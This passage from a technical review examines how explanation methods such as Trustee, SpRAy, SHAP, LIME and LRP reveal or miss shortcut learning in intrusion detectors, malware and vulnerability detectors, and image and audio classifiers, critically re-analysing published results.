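Kitsune outputs a reconstruction error, so Jacobs and colleagues extracted a regression tree that predicts this error. They used 300,000 packets, half of them from the attack. The full tree had an R² of 0.99, and a version with three branches still reached 0.94. The smaller tree uses two tests, both on the number of recent packets from the same sender, one over about a minute and the other over 1.5 seconds. When the longer window contains more than roughly 2,700 packets, the tree predicts an error of 12.49, while the highest error Kitsune gave to harmless traffic was about 6.9.

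To test this, they spaced out some of the attack's packets without changing their order. Mirai had flooded the local network with requests to find other devices, at about six times the normal packet rate. In the altered recordings, the infected devices sent the same requests at rates below 50, 70 or 90 packets per second. Kitsune's errors fell as the attack slowed, until they were within the range for harmless traffic.

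Unlike in the VPN case, changing what the tree had identified changed the detector's output. But all 115 of Kitsune's features depend on packet counts, so slowing the attack changed all of them, and it even caused unusually high errors for some harmless packets. The test therefore confirms that volume matters, but not that those two counts matter most. Jacobs and colleagues limit their conclusion to this attack.

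### Telling a shortcut from a simple task

Whether a small tree reveals a shortcut or a simple task depends on why its features separate the classes.

| Feature in the tree | Why it separated the classes | Does it follow from the attack or activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Byte 49 | most VPN recordings lacked Ethernet headers | no |
| TTL bits | attacks had passed a router | no |
| Missing second packet | scans in the dataset sent only one | only for some scans |
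| Largest reply | the server returned stolen memory | yes, but downloads share it |
| Packet volume | infected devices scanned the network quickly | yes, but only for fast scans |

A detection task is simple if the attack necessarily produces the feature used to detect it and harmless traffic on the same network rarely has that feature. For example, an attack that overwhelms a server with packets has to send many of them, so counting packets is a reasonable way to detect it, and making the detector more complicated would not help.

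The same rule can be sound on one network and a shortcut on another. A limit on reply size might work well for a server that only sends short messages, but the same tree would raise constant false alarms on a server that offers downloads. Experts can also be wrong about which features make sense. In a January 2025 editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a rule that looks suspicious at first may turn out to be valid and teach the experts something new.

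### Trustee in later work

Beltiukov and colleagues used Trustee to decide what data to collect next. They trained four models to detect password guessing on a campus network and tested them on traffic between cloud services. All four had a perfect F1 in training but only 0.56 to 0.66 in the test. Trustee's trees showed that the models relied almost entirely on TTL, because nearly all the machines that sent harmless traffic had the same TTL.

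With a more varied set of machines, the test scores rose only to between 0.61 and 0.78, and new trees showed that the models had switched to using the server's initial window size. The researchers then changed the attack to use a separate connection for each guess and added more varied harmless traffic, and the scores rose to between 0.92 and 0.95. It isn't clear how much of that gain came from removing the second shortcut, since the attack and the harmless traffic had both changed.

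Willinger and colleagues, who include the creators of Trustee, report on nine models from eight papers. All nine had F1 scores close to 1, but none was credible by their definition, which requires that a model work in new settings and that people understand its decisions. They chose the papers through an informal survey of work they could reproduce, so the result can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. They also say they have used Trustee mainly on supervised models and that a decision tree can't mimic every model.

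Kumar and Thing (2024) applied Trustee to deep-learning intrusion detectors together with SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the input features. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues developed ShortcutCatcher to try to replace the expert with an automatic search for shortcuts. It compares a model's behaviour on its training data with its behaviour on data from a different setting.

#### Pruning can remove the shortcut

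*Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods*, a bachelor's thesis by Jingya Fu (Leiden University, 2026), shows a weakness of pruning by branch size. Fu trained a neural network to detect attacks on a car's internal network and explained it with Trustee. Pruning reduced the explanation from a 95-node tree to a single test, which raises an alarm if two messages of the same type arrive within 3.41 milliseconds of each other on the same interface.

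This one test matched 96.1% of the neural network's decisions on 10,000 stretches of traffic, but a tree that never raised an alarm would still have matched 89.0%, because the network raised only 1,096 alarms. The pruned tree reproduced 720 of them.

The pruned tree missed all 141 alarms in recordings of attacks through the car's diagnostic system. The full tree missed only one, because it had a branch that tested whether any message came from an interface called can9. Of the 147 stretches of traffic this branch covered, 140 were diagnostic attacks. Jingya Fu suspects a shortcut specific to that interface. Anyone who read only the pruned tree would have missed this possible shortcut, even though that tree had higher fidelity on this data (96.1%, compared with 95.4% for the full tree).

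Pruning is especially likely to remove shortcuts for rare attacks, since their branches classify few examples. The Heartbleed branch remained after pruning because Jacobs and colleagues had made that class as large as the others. In the original data, the branch would have covered 11 of 2.8 million flows.

#### Detectors trained only on normal traffic

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) challenge Trustee most directly in *IDSForge*. They trained an autoencoder on harmless traffic and gave Trustee only harmless flows and the autoencoder's decisions about them. They report that Trustee's trees agreed with the autoencoder on 50.71% of test flows from CIC-IDS2017, 59.56% from its 2018 successor and 46.85% from a third dataset. SCD-Tree, a rival method that extracts rules, reached 92.83% to 94.75%.

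Fu and colleagues propose replacing such explanations with IDSForge, a detector made of readable rules, such as one requiring the average packet length to be between 120 and 860 bytes. It raises an alarm if a flow fits none of its rules. Because the rules are both the detector and the explanation, fidelity is 100% by definition, which avoids the problem of an unfaithful surrogate. The rules could still use an artefact. Anyone who read them would be able to see it, but CIC-IDS2017 alone produced 15,850 rules.

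The low fidelity figures for Trustee may not measure fidelity at all. On CIC-IDS2017, its tree labelled 38.44% of harmless flows and 99.81% of attacks correctly. If 80% of the test flows were harmless, its accuracy against the true labels was

0.80 × 38.44% + 0.20 × 99.81% = 50.71%

which is exactly the published fidelity. The same calculation reproduces the figures for the other three explanation methods on that dataset, and for all four on the 2018 dataset if 83% of the flows were harmless. Fidelity and accuracy should match this closely only if the autoencoder made practically no mistakes, or if Fu and colleagues compared the trees with the true labels by accident. The figures for the third dataset don't follow this pattern.

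Their method is nevertheless harder to apply to one-class detectors when only normal traffic is available. Jacobs and colleagues had attack packets to run through Kitsune, so their tree could learn what made Kitsune's errors rise. Normal traffic alone triggers few alarms, so a tree trained on it has little information about what the detector would do during an attack.

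## Finding one wrong cue across many explanations

A surrogate tree summarises a whole detector but may use features the detector doesn't need. Researchers can instead explain many of the detector's own outputs and look for a pattern in the explanations. One heatmap that highlights the corner of a photograph may be a fluke, but if a fifth of the heatmaps for one class highlight the same corner, the model has probably learned to use it.

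The simplest way to combine heatmaps is to average them. This works if the cue affects nearly every input, like the high-frequency noise in the defect detector, but works badly if the cue is rare. A watermark that receives half the relevance in 4% of the images contributes only 2% of the average. Clustering the heatmaps can pick out such a small group of images.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group a model's heatmaps automatically. They applied it to one class of images at a time:

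1. Compute an LRP heatmap for each of the n images.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to its k most similar ones, with k = log n.
4. Look for groups with many links inside them and few to the rest.
5. Inspect examples from each group.

Step 4 uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

W has a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and 0 elsewhere, and D has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The n eigenvalues of L describe how well the links connect the heatmaps. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups that have no links between them.

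Suppose four heatmaps highlight a horse and are all linked to one another, while two others highlight a corner and are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 and 4, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. Adding one stray link between the groups changes the three smallest eigenvalues to 0, 0.49 and 2.43. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second, called an *eigengap*, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.

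For the older classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, watermarks in portrait photographs and watermarks in landscape photographs. The watermark probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares heatmaps by location on the grid, and the mark's position depends on the shape of the photograph. Clustering the photographs themselves, rather than the heatmaps, grouped them by scene and colour.

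Test scores were much less informative. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two classifiers' scores for each class, and horses didn't stand out, although birds, dogs and sheep did. They then measured recall on horse pictures with and without each cue. The watermark raised the older classifier's recall considerably but made little difference to the neural network's.

Hurdles seemed to help both classifiers, but the heatmaps indicated that the neural network was responding to horses photographed from the front in mid-jump, not to the hurdles. A difference in scores can therefore suggest the wrong cue, even when someone has thought to test for a particular one.

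### The aeroplane borders

SpRAy also revealed the neural network's reliance on image borders, which the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all twenty classes. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the edge pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain strip of sky.

To check the finding, the researchers padded the same photographs in other ways. Random noise in the border lowered the network's aeroplane output the most, while sky blue lowered it much less. On pictures without an aeroplane, plain borders of a suitable colour raised the output, and had more effect at the top and bottom than at the sides. This confirms that the network used the border. But they report average changes in output, not how many pictures the network then misclassified. Most of the relevance for aeroplanes was also still on the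 aeroplanes.

Later work made the method more general. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) ranks classes by how cleanly their heatmaps separate into clusters, so a person can check the most suspicious ones first. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) points out that the heatmaps can come from any explanation method. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans.

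### An independent test of SpRAy

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on nine image datasets in which they already knew the misleading cue. In most of the datasets, only 10 of the 500 images in an affected class were exceptions to the link between cue and class label. They used SpRAy to sort the images by cue, because many repair methods need images labelled this way.

SpRAy sorted the images almost perfectly when the cue was background brightness, but did much worse when it was a watermark whose opacity was correlated with smiling. It put 30 images in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, and only 6 of them belonged there. When the cue was gender and the task was to recognise blond hair, SpRAy produced no usable labels. In four of the nine datasets, Delzer and Bender couldn't get usable labels for both classes.

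Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots of the heatmaps. They also tried many settings and doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue would have reached the same result.

Noticing that a cue exists is easier than labelling every image correctly, though. Bold watermarks appeared on 20% of the faces in the group of 30, compared with 2% of unsmiling faces in general, which might be enough for a person to notice them. In some of the failures, SpRAy also found other cues. It grouped tissue images by a black bar that appeared only on healthy samples, and it grouped images in the hair dataset by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as distractions because they were looking for other cues, but an auditor would want to know about both.

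SpRAy also works less well if the model uses the same cue in every image, because the heatmaps then form a single group and no cluster stands apart. An average heatmap is more useful in that case.

### The app store in Android malware detection

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* examines a detector that classifies Android apps as malicious or benign. Researchers often take their apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. An app picked at random from AndroZoo has about an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, but an app flagged by at least ten virus scanners has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese store. Researchers who ignore this end up with benign apps mostly from one store and malware mostly from others.

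The researchers built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. One added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, and the other added 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. They trained a linear classifier on each dataset, using two published ways of describing an app. DREBIN lists features such as permissions and web addresses, while OPSEQS uses sequences of low-level instructions.

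| | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

With DREBIN, the number of malicious apps missed per thousand rose from 36 to 154. Accuracy hardly changed because ten in every eleven apps are benign.

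The explanation suggested a reason that these scores could not reveal. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, shared across all apps, so its weights summarise all its decisions. The address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a benign app, presumably because apps from Google's store often link to it, so the classifier had partly learned where an app came from.

The second dataset is an independent check because it removes the difference between stores. It confirms that the store matters, but not that this one address explains the drop. Recall fell even further for OPSEQS, which contains no web addresses. Its instruction sequences may also reveal the store, or malware that gets into Google Play may be harder to recognise. Deleting the address from the data would show how much it contributed.

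The researchers also trained a new classifier for each dataset, so the first one could have done much worse on malware from Google Play than the drop suggests. In another of their experiments, two systems identified programmers partly by unused template code that the programmers pasted into every file. Removing this code from the test files cut accuracy by 48%, but retraining the systems without it reduced the loss to between 6% and 7%.

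### Brackets and number tokens in VulDeePecker

VulDeePecker, the neural network that did worse than a linear classifier at finding vulnerable code, looks for places where a program may write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. It reads up to 50 *tokens* (names, numbers and symbols). Before training, a script replaces variable names and numbers with generic tokens such as VAR0 and INT1.

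The researchers computed LRP scores for the whole training set, took the ten most relevant tokens in each snippet, and counted how often each token appeared. INT1 was among the ten in 70.8% of snippets, an opening bracket in 61.1% and an asterisk in 47.2%. Closing square brackets and commas were also among the most frequent. This pattern could not be seen from the network's AUROC of 0.984.

They conclude that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artefacts, because the number tokens often stand for memory sizes and some sizes occur almost only in harmless code. But the network doesn't receive those sizes, since 32 becomes INT1, as would any other number in that position. The list is better evidence that the network can't be checking whether the data fit into the memory.

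The counts also need a baseline. If a snippet has 50 tokens and five are opening brackets, ten tokens picked at random will include at least one bracket 69% of the time. A figure of 61.1% may therefore reflect only how common brackets are in code.

The linear classifier provides an independent check. Its input shows which runs of three tokens a snippet contains, but not how they fit together, yet it detected more of the vulnerable snippets than VulDeePecker did. So a model can score well on this dataset without using the logic of the code. The researchers think VulDeePecker probably doesn't use it either. Rearranging the code in the test snippets and running VulDeePecker again would test this directly.

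### Naming recurring sounds

Someone still has to look at each cluster and work out what its members have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, hand part of this work to language models. Their method has four steps:

1. Silence different combinations of 100-millisecond segments in a clip and record how the classifier's output changes. A random forest trained on these results estimates how important each segment is.
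2. Keep the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. Give a text model each audio model's descriptions of 30 clips per class, and have it name five concepts that recur in that class but not in others. Keep a concept if at least three of the six audio models led to it.

For a controlled test, they chose five target sounds and paired each with a sound that often accompanies it. They trained one classifier on target clips that contained the accompanying sound and another on target clips that didn't. They tested both classifiers with and without the accompanying sound. Recall here is the average of recall on the target clips and recall on all other clips.

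| Target and accompanying sound | Trained with it: recall with → without | Trained without it: recall with → without | Concepts named for the first classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 → 0.868 | 0.801 → 0.899 | laughter, applause |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 → 0.797 | 0.821 → 0.856 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 → 0.713 | 0.845 → 0.762 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
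| Car, male speech | 0.897 → 0.767 | 0.813 → 0.807 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 → 0.579 | 0.829 → 0.829 | speaking, water splashing |

Four of the five classifiers trained with an accompanying sound did significantly worse without it, so Bolaños and colleagues count those four as having learned the shortcut. Their method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts. For birds it found only "continuous sound", and a person would have to listen to the clips to trace that back to wind.

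The bird shortcut may also have been weaker than it looks. The clips with and without wind are different recordings, and the classifier trained without wind also did worse on the windless ones, by 0.083, nearly half the other classifier's drop of 0.176.

Bolaños and colleagues stress that laughter and speech never appeared among the concepts for the classifiers trained without them. This is weak evidence if, as seems likely, those explanations came from clips that contained no laughter or speech. The dog classifier is a better control, because its clips contained a clock that it hadn't learned to use, and the method didn't name the clock. But this is only one case, and the audio models might have failed to detect a quiet clock. Describing randomly chosen segments of the same clips would show whether the explanations add anything to a list of the sounds present.

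The audio models also made mistakes, such as describing applause as an explosion. Requiring three of them to agree removes some errors but can discard a correct answer. One of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, produced the expected concept for all ten classifiers by itself, though nobody could have known in advance that it would be the best.

### Few applications to anomaly detectors

All of these examples are classifiers. No published study seems to use SpRAy to look for shortcuts in an anomaly detector. The closest work is on images: Kauffmann and colleagues averaged frequency explanations, and De Santis and colleagues sorted PatchCore's distances into recurring features.

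In security, *DeepAID* (2021) explains the alarms of detectors trained only on normal data, but one at a time. For an anomaly x, it searches for a similar input x* that the detector accepts as normal. If the detector is an autoencoder, DeepAID tries to minimise

‖x* − x‖₂ + λ‖x* − x‖₀

while keeping the reconstruction error of x* below the alarm threshold. The first term is the distance between the two inputs, and the second counts the features that differ, with λ setting its weight. The explanation is the difference x − x*. This suits a one-class detector, which has learned nothing about attacks and can only register how an input departs from normal data.

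Researchers could cluster these differences as SpRAy clusters heatmaps. If changing only the time-to-live value would cancel most alarms in a benchmark, that would be as suspicious as a cluster of heatmaps that highlight a watermark.

*Rules Refine the Riddle* (2024) and *Ano2Rule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarise the whole detector as a set of rules for security applications. Rules can cover all of a detector's behaviour, but, like Trustee's trees, they may not reproduce it faithfully.

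Clustering may also be less informative for anomaly detectors. Real anomalies are rare and varied, so a cue may not recur often enough to form a group. Benchmark attacks are plentiful, but their explanations would probably cluster by attack type even if the detector were sound, because attacks of the same type, such as floods or scans, resemble each other. An analyst would still have to check the packets to see whether the features each cluster shares have anything to do with the attack.

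## When explanations miss or misstate a shortcut

People found most of the shortcuts described so far by noticing that an explanation highlighted something odd. We can't tell from these cases how often an explanation looks normal when the model relies on a shortcut, or looks suspicious when it doesn't. Researchers can measure both by planting a shortcut.

### Looking for a planted shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They added an artefact (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To test whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the artefact to images the model had put in other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the affected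 class. They treated a model as having learned the shortcut if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three artefacts.

They then produced heatmaps with four methods, all based on how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. The table gives the range of structural similarity over the four methods for the hospital tag. Identical images score 1, and Adebayo and colleagues regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

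| Structural similarity | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's heatmap of a tagged image, compared with a mask of the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Clean model's heatmap of a tagged image, compared with a mask of the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Shortcut and clean models' heatmaps of the same untagged image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

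The heatmaps highlighted the tag both when the model used it and when the model ignored it. For dogs, they highlighted it almost equally in the two cases. With the simplest method, the plain gradient of the output, the heatmap matched the tag slightly better for the clean model (0.76) than for the model with the shortcut (0.71). A bright tag in that heatmap therefore couldn't show which of the two models had produced it.

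The last row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and inspects images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps wouldn't alert this auditor. Their figures are less clear, because for three of the four methods the similarity between the two models' heatmaps was only 0.32 to 0.42. But two clean models trained separately might differ just as much, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

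The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw heatmaps, and others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A third group saw *concept scores*, which measure how much a class depends on predefined concepts, such as stripes. The control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned some participants about possible artefacts.

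| Median rating | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When participants were not warned, explanations lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3, which indicates slightly more doubt but not rejection. Only participants who were warned and saw concept scores rejected the model, and concept scores work only if someone has already thought of the right concept.

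Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information that people can't see. For each artefact, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it on synthetic pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their explanation heatmaps and tested it on models it hadn't seen. On one set of pictures, it classified 98.7% to 100% of heatmaps correctly. It did almost exactly as well on artefact-free pictures from an unaffected class, where a person would see nothing unusual. On the other set, it classified 72% to 83% of heatmaps correctly overall, but only 59% to 69% for artefact-free pictures from an unaffected class.

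An auditor couldn't use this classifier to find an unknown shortcut, because it had learned from 140 models that Cardozo and colleagues had labelled as having or lacking this shortcut. The classifier may also have recognised some side effect of training on altered pictures.

A more basic worry is that heatmaps may highlight whatever stands out. *Feature salience* (2026) describes models trained on three versions of an image dataset: one without watermarks, one with translucent watermarks tied to the class, and one with translucent watermarks unrelated to it. The explanation methods behaved much like edge-detection filters, which don't use the model at all. The methods also gave the watermarks much less importance when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. The paper concludes that visibility affects attributions more than what the model has learned does,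 and calls for re-examining earlier successes. This objection doesn't apply to the watermark in the PASCAL VOC horse pictures, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed its effect by editing the pictures.

### Explainers that disagree

An auditor could try to catch such errors by using two explanation methods and trusting whatever they agree on. Kumar and Thing (2024) tried this with Trustee and SHAP on four autoencoder-based intrusion detectors: Kitsune; HorusEye, which has a single streamlined autoencoder; ENIDrift, which converts each packet into 200 numbers that have no individual meaning; and HELAD, which adds a second network that predicts future anomaly scores from past ones.

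SHAP explains individual outputs and Trustee summarises the whole detector, so the researchers compared them on one branch of the tree at a time. They took examples that followed a given path through Trustee's tree and calculated

agreement = (features on the path that SHAP also ranks as most important) / (features on the path)

They averaged this over three paths. The table gives their results on the Mirai botnet recording. Fidelity here is R², so a tree with a fidelity of 0 does no better than always predicting the detector's average output.

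| Detector | Fidelity of full tree | Fidelity after pruning to ten branches | Agreement with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.167 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | about 0 | 0.381 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | about 0 | 0 |
| HELAD | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

For HELAD, SHAP first ran out of memory and then took too long. Kumar and Thing conclude that the two methods conflict for Kitsune and ENIDrift but agree for HorusEye.

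The agreement on HorusEye is hard to accept. A score of 0.381 means that SHAP's list lacked most of the features on the tree's paths. The tree also predicted HorusEye's output less accurately than a constant would have, so agreement with the tree is not evidence about the detector. Kitsune's score seems to be a mistake, since the paper gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 for its three paths, which average 0.367. The two detectors would then have nearly the same score.

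Some of the conflict may also be superficial. The score counts only identical features as matches, but Kitsune's features include many versions of the same quantity. SHAP's top three were all packet counts, taken over different periods or for different groups of packets. Trustee's top three were another packet count and two measures of how packet sizes in two streams vary together. Both methods therefore pointed to packet volume, even though they shared none of their top three features.

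Even a single method can produce different explanations of the same detector. Jacobs and colleagues had also used Trustee on Kitsune and this recording. Their three-branch tree had an R² of 0.94 and used only packet counts, while Kumar and Thing's tree had an R² of 0.697 and also used packet sizes. One difference is that Jacobs and colleagues took half of their packets from the attack, whereas attack traffic makes up about 84% of the full recording.

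SHAP can also conflict with *LIME*, another method that explains one output at a time. In *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023) compared the two on 140 flows from a botnet detector and found a disagreement rate of 25.5% between their top three features. For one false alarm, SHAP gave a lot of weight to the connection state and LIME gave it very little. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared the two methods' feature rankings for a neural network trained on NSL-KDD and found a correlation of −0.137, so features ranked high by one method tended to rank slightly lower in the other.

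When two lists conflict like this, an auditor has reason not to treat either as a complete account of the detector, but can't tell from the conflict alone which is wrong. Agreement between the lists is only weak reassurance, because two methods can share the same flaw.

### Explanations based on impossible traffic

LIME and SHAP share one such flaw: both run the detector on altered inputs that may be impossible. LIME creates many random variations of a flow, records the detector's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to variations close to the original. SHAP keeps some of the flow's features and fills in the rest from background examples, repeats this for many combinations of features, and averages the difference each feature makes.

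Suppose a flow's smallest, average and largest packets are 60, 500 and 1,500 bytes, and those of a background flow are 40, 50 and 60 bytes. If SHAP keeps only the average from the first flow and takes the other two values from the background flow, it gives the detector a flow whose average packet is 500 bytes and whose largest is 60, which is impossible. The training data contains nothing like this, so the detector's output may have little to do with how it treats real traffic, but SHAP still uses that output in the explanation.

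El-Mahmoud and colleagues propose restricting explanation methods to a *rule-valid set*, which contains every input that obeys a written list of rules. Some rules limit individual values, such as requiring that durations not be negative. Others compare values, such as requiring the largest packet to be at least as large as the average one. There are also protocol rules, such as allowing TCP flags only in TCP traffic, and rules that keep calculated features consistent with the values they come from.

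They also prove that if two detectors return the same information for every rule-valid query, an explanation method that makes only rule-valid queries must give both the same explanation, provided that it makes the same random choices each time. This is because the method's first query is the same for both detectors and has the same result, so its second query is also the same, and so on until it finishes.

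If the method also makes impossible queries, this guarantee no longer holds. In an example adapted from the paper, one detector always outputs 0 and another outputs the number of TCP flags in a flow. On a network with only UDP traffic, that number is always 0, so the detectors behave identically. A method that tries other values will still report that the second detector uses TCP flags.

The theorem doesn't make a rule-valid explanation correct. A method that blamed the port number for every alarm would satisfy it too.

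El-Mahmoud and colleagues built protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP and two other methods. Their version of LIME picks a protocol, draws the discrete features from training flows with that protocol, adds noise to the continuous features, and corrects any rule violations. They made 12 comparisons with standard LIME, using three types of classifier on each of four datasets.

In six of these, covering all three classifiers on UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, standard LIME looked perfectly repeatable because it listed the same top features on every run. The protocol-aware version's average overlap between runs was only 0.575, with individual results from 0.39 to 0.86. Overlap is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For two lists of five features, sharing three would give 0.43 and sharing four would give 0.67.

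A perfect repeatability score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is reliable. The protocol-aware version's lower score also doesn't show that standard LIME was wrong, because that version changed both the sampling and the repair of broken rules, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It may also vary more because it draws from a wider range of flows, including some with a different protocol from the one it is explaining. The researchers also didn't measure how often standard LIME broke the rules.

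They also measured *faithfulness*, the correlation between the importance a method gives to features and the effect of replacing those features with their average values. For LIME, this correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four with the neural network. For that network, LIME's average faithfulness over the four datasets fell from 0.28 to −0.07 with the protocol-aware version. However, faithfulness can't show which version is better, because replacing values with averages can itself create impossible flows.

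The protocol-aware version also did better in another test, though both versions scored low. After an attack had altered some of a flow's features, standard LIME scored 0.064 for ranking an altered feature first, and the protocol-aware version scored 0.152.

### Features that only cancel noise

Even with valid inputs and a perfect detector, an attribution can give importance to a feature that contains no information about the anomaly. Such a feature is called a *suppressor variable*. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate this with two features. Let z be 1 for an attack and −1 for harmless traffic, and let η be random noise:

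x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

A detector that calculates x₁ − x₂ gets z exactly right, because the noise cancels out. The table shows four equally common cases, with noise of 3 or −3.

| Case | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Output if x₂ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 (wrong) |
| Attack | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 (wrong) |
| Harmless | −4 | −3 | −1 | −4 |

By itself, x₂ is useless for detecting attacks, since each of its values is as common in attacks as in harmless traffic. But in the first row, both LRP and SHAP divide the output of 1 into 4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. Setting x₂ to zero cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%, so a test that removes features would also rate x₂ as important. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists LIME, plain gradients, permutation importance and pixel-flipping among the methods with the same problem.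 Many popular methods did poorly for this reason on the benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), where the correct answers are known.

Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a reading is high. The hour of the day could play the same role in intrusion detection. Suppose ordinary traffic rises and falls with the working day, while attacks are equally likely at any hour. A good detector would compare the packet count with what is normal for that hour. The hour would therefore appear as relevant in an explanation, and an auditor who knew that timestamps had given away the labels in other datasets might wrongly suspect a shortcut.

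The attribution correctly shows that the detector's output depends on x₂, but this dependence isn't evidence that x₂ reveals attacks. The effect of changing x₂ also depends on how an auditor changes it. If the noise itself increases by 2, both features rise by 2 and the output stays the same. If the auditor raises only the recorded value of x₂ by 2, the output falls by 2.

Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should give importance to a feature only if that feature is statistically associated with the right answer. The *Pattern* method meets this standard here by using the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

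A method that met this standard would avoid a false alarm about x₂ but could miss real shortcuts, which is a serious drawback when looking for them. In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, it would miss the shortcut by giving no importance to either the horizontal or the vertical position, because only the two together indicate the correct answer.

### Testing what an explanation suggests

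People who use explanations to look for shortcuts can reply that an explanation only has to suggest a hypothesis for an intervention to test. Adebayo and colleagues found support for a limited version of this argument. They advise using heatmaps to check for a visible cue the auditor already suspects, on images that contain the cue and for the class it is supposed to indicate.

Nadeem and colleagues demonstrate the approach on CTU-13, a dataset of botnet traffic, using a classifier with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 86.4%. SHAP showed that the classifier relied heavily on the destination port, the source port and the start time. The start time was a count of seconds since 1970, so every future flow would have a higher value than any in the training data. The classifier had rated one harmless flow 65% likely to be malicious. When the researchers moved that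 flow's start time back by four weeks, the classifier rated it 94% likely to be harmless.

This result comes from one flow, but it directly confirms that the start time can change the classifier's prediction. When the researchers retrained the classifier without the start time and source port, balanced accuracy fell to 74.4%. That drop is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because removing a suppressor would also lower accuracy. The better reason to distrust the start time is that the recording schedule created its relation to attacks.

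Sometimes an explanation makes sense only alongside the training data. The same classifier missed a malicious flow largely because the flow used port 3389. Attackers often target the remote-desktop service on that port, but in the training data most of the machines using it were harmless.

Interventions can also contradict an explanation. For example, altering the three bytes in Trustee's tree left the VPN classifier's score unchanged. Kumar and Thing found another case when they ran Jacobs and colleagues' test, which uses a slowed-down Mirai attack, on the other three detectors. Trustee's tree for HELAD had a packet count as its top feature, but HELAD's anomaly scores hardly changed. HorusEye's scores fell, though less than Kitsune's had, and ENIDrift's showed no clear pattern. The researchers learned more from this test than from the trees about how these detectors respond to packet volume.

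### When no suspicious feature appears

Testing a hypothesis doesn't help if the explanations never suggest one. The cue may be missing from the inputs the auditor inspects. If it occurs in 1% of inputs, the chance that 50 randomly chosen explanations include no example of it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The auditor would need 299 explanations to have a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least once, and might still not recognise it.

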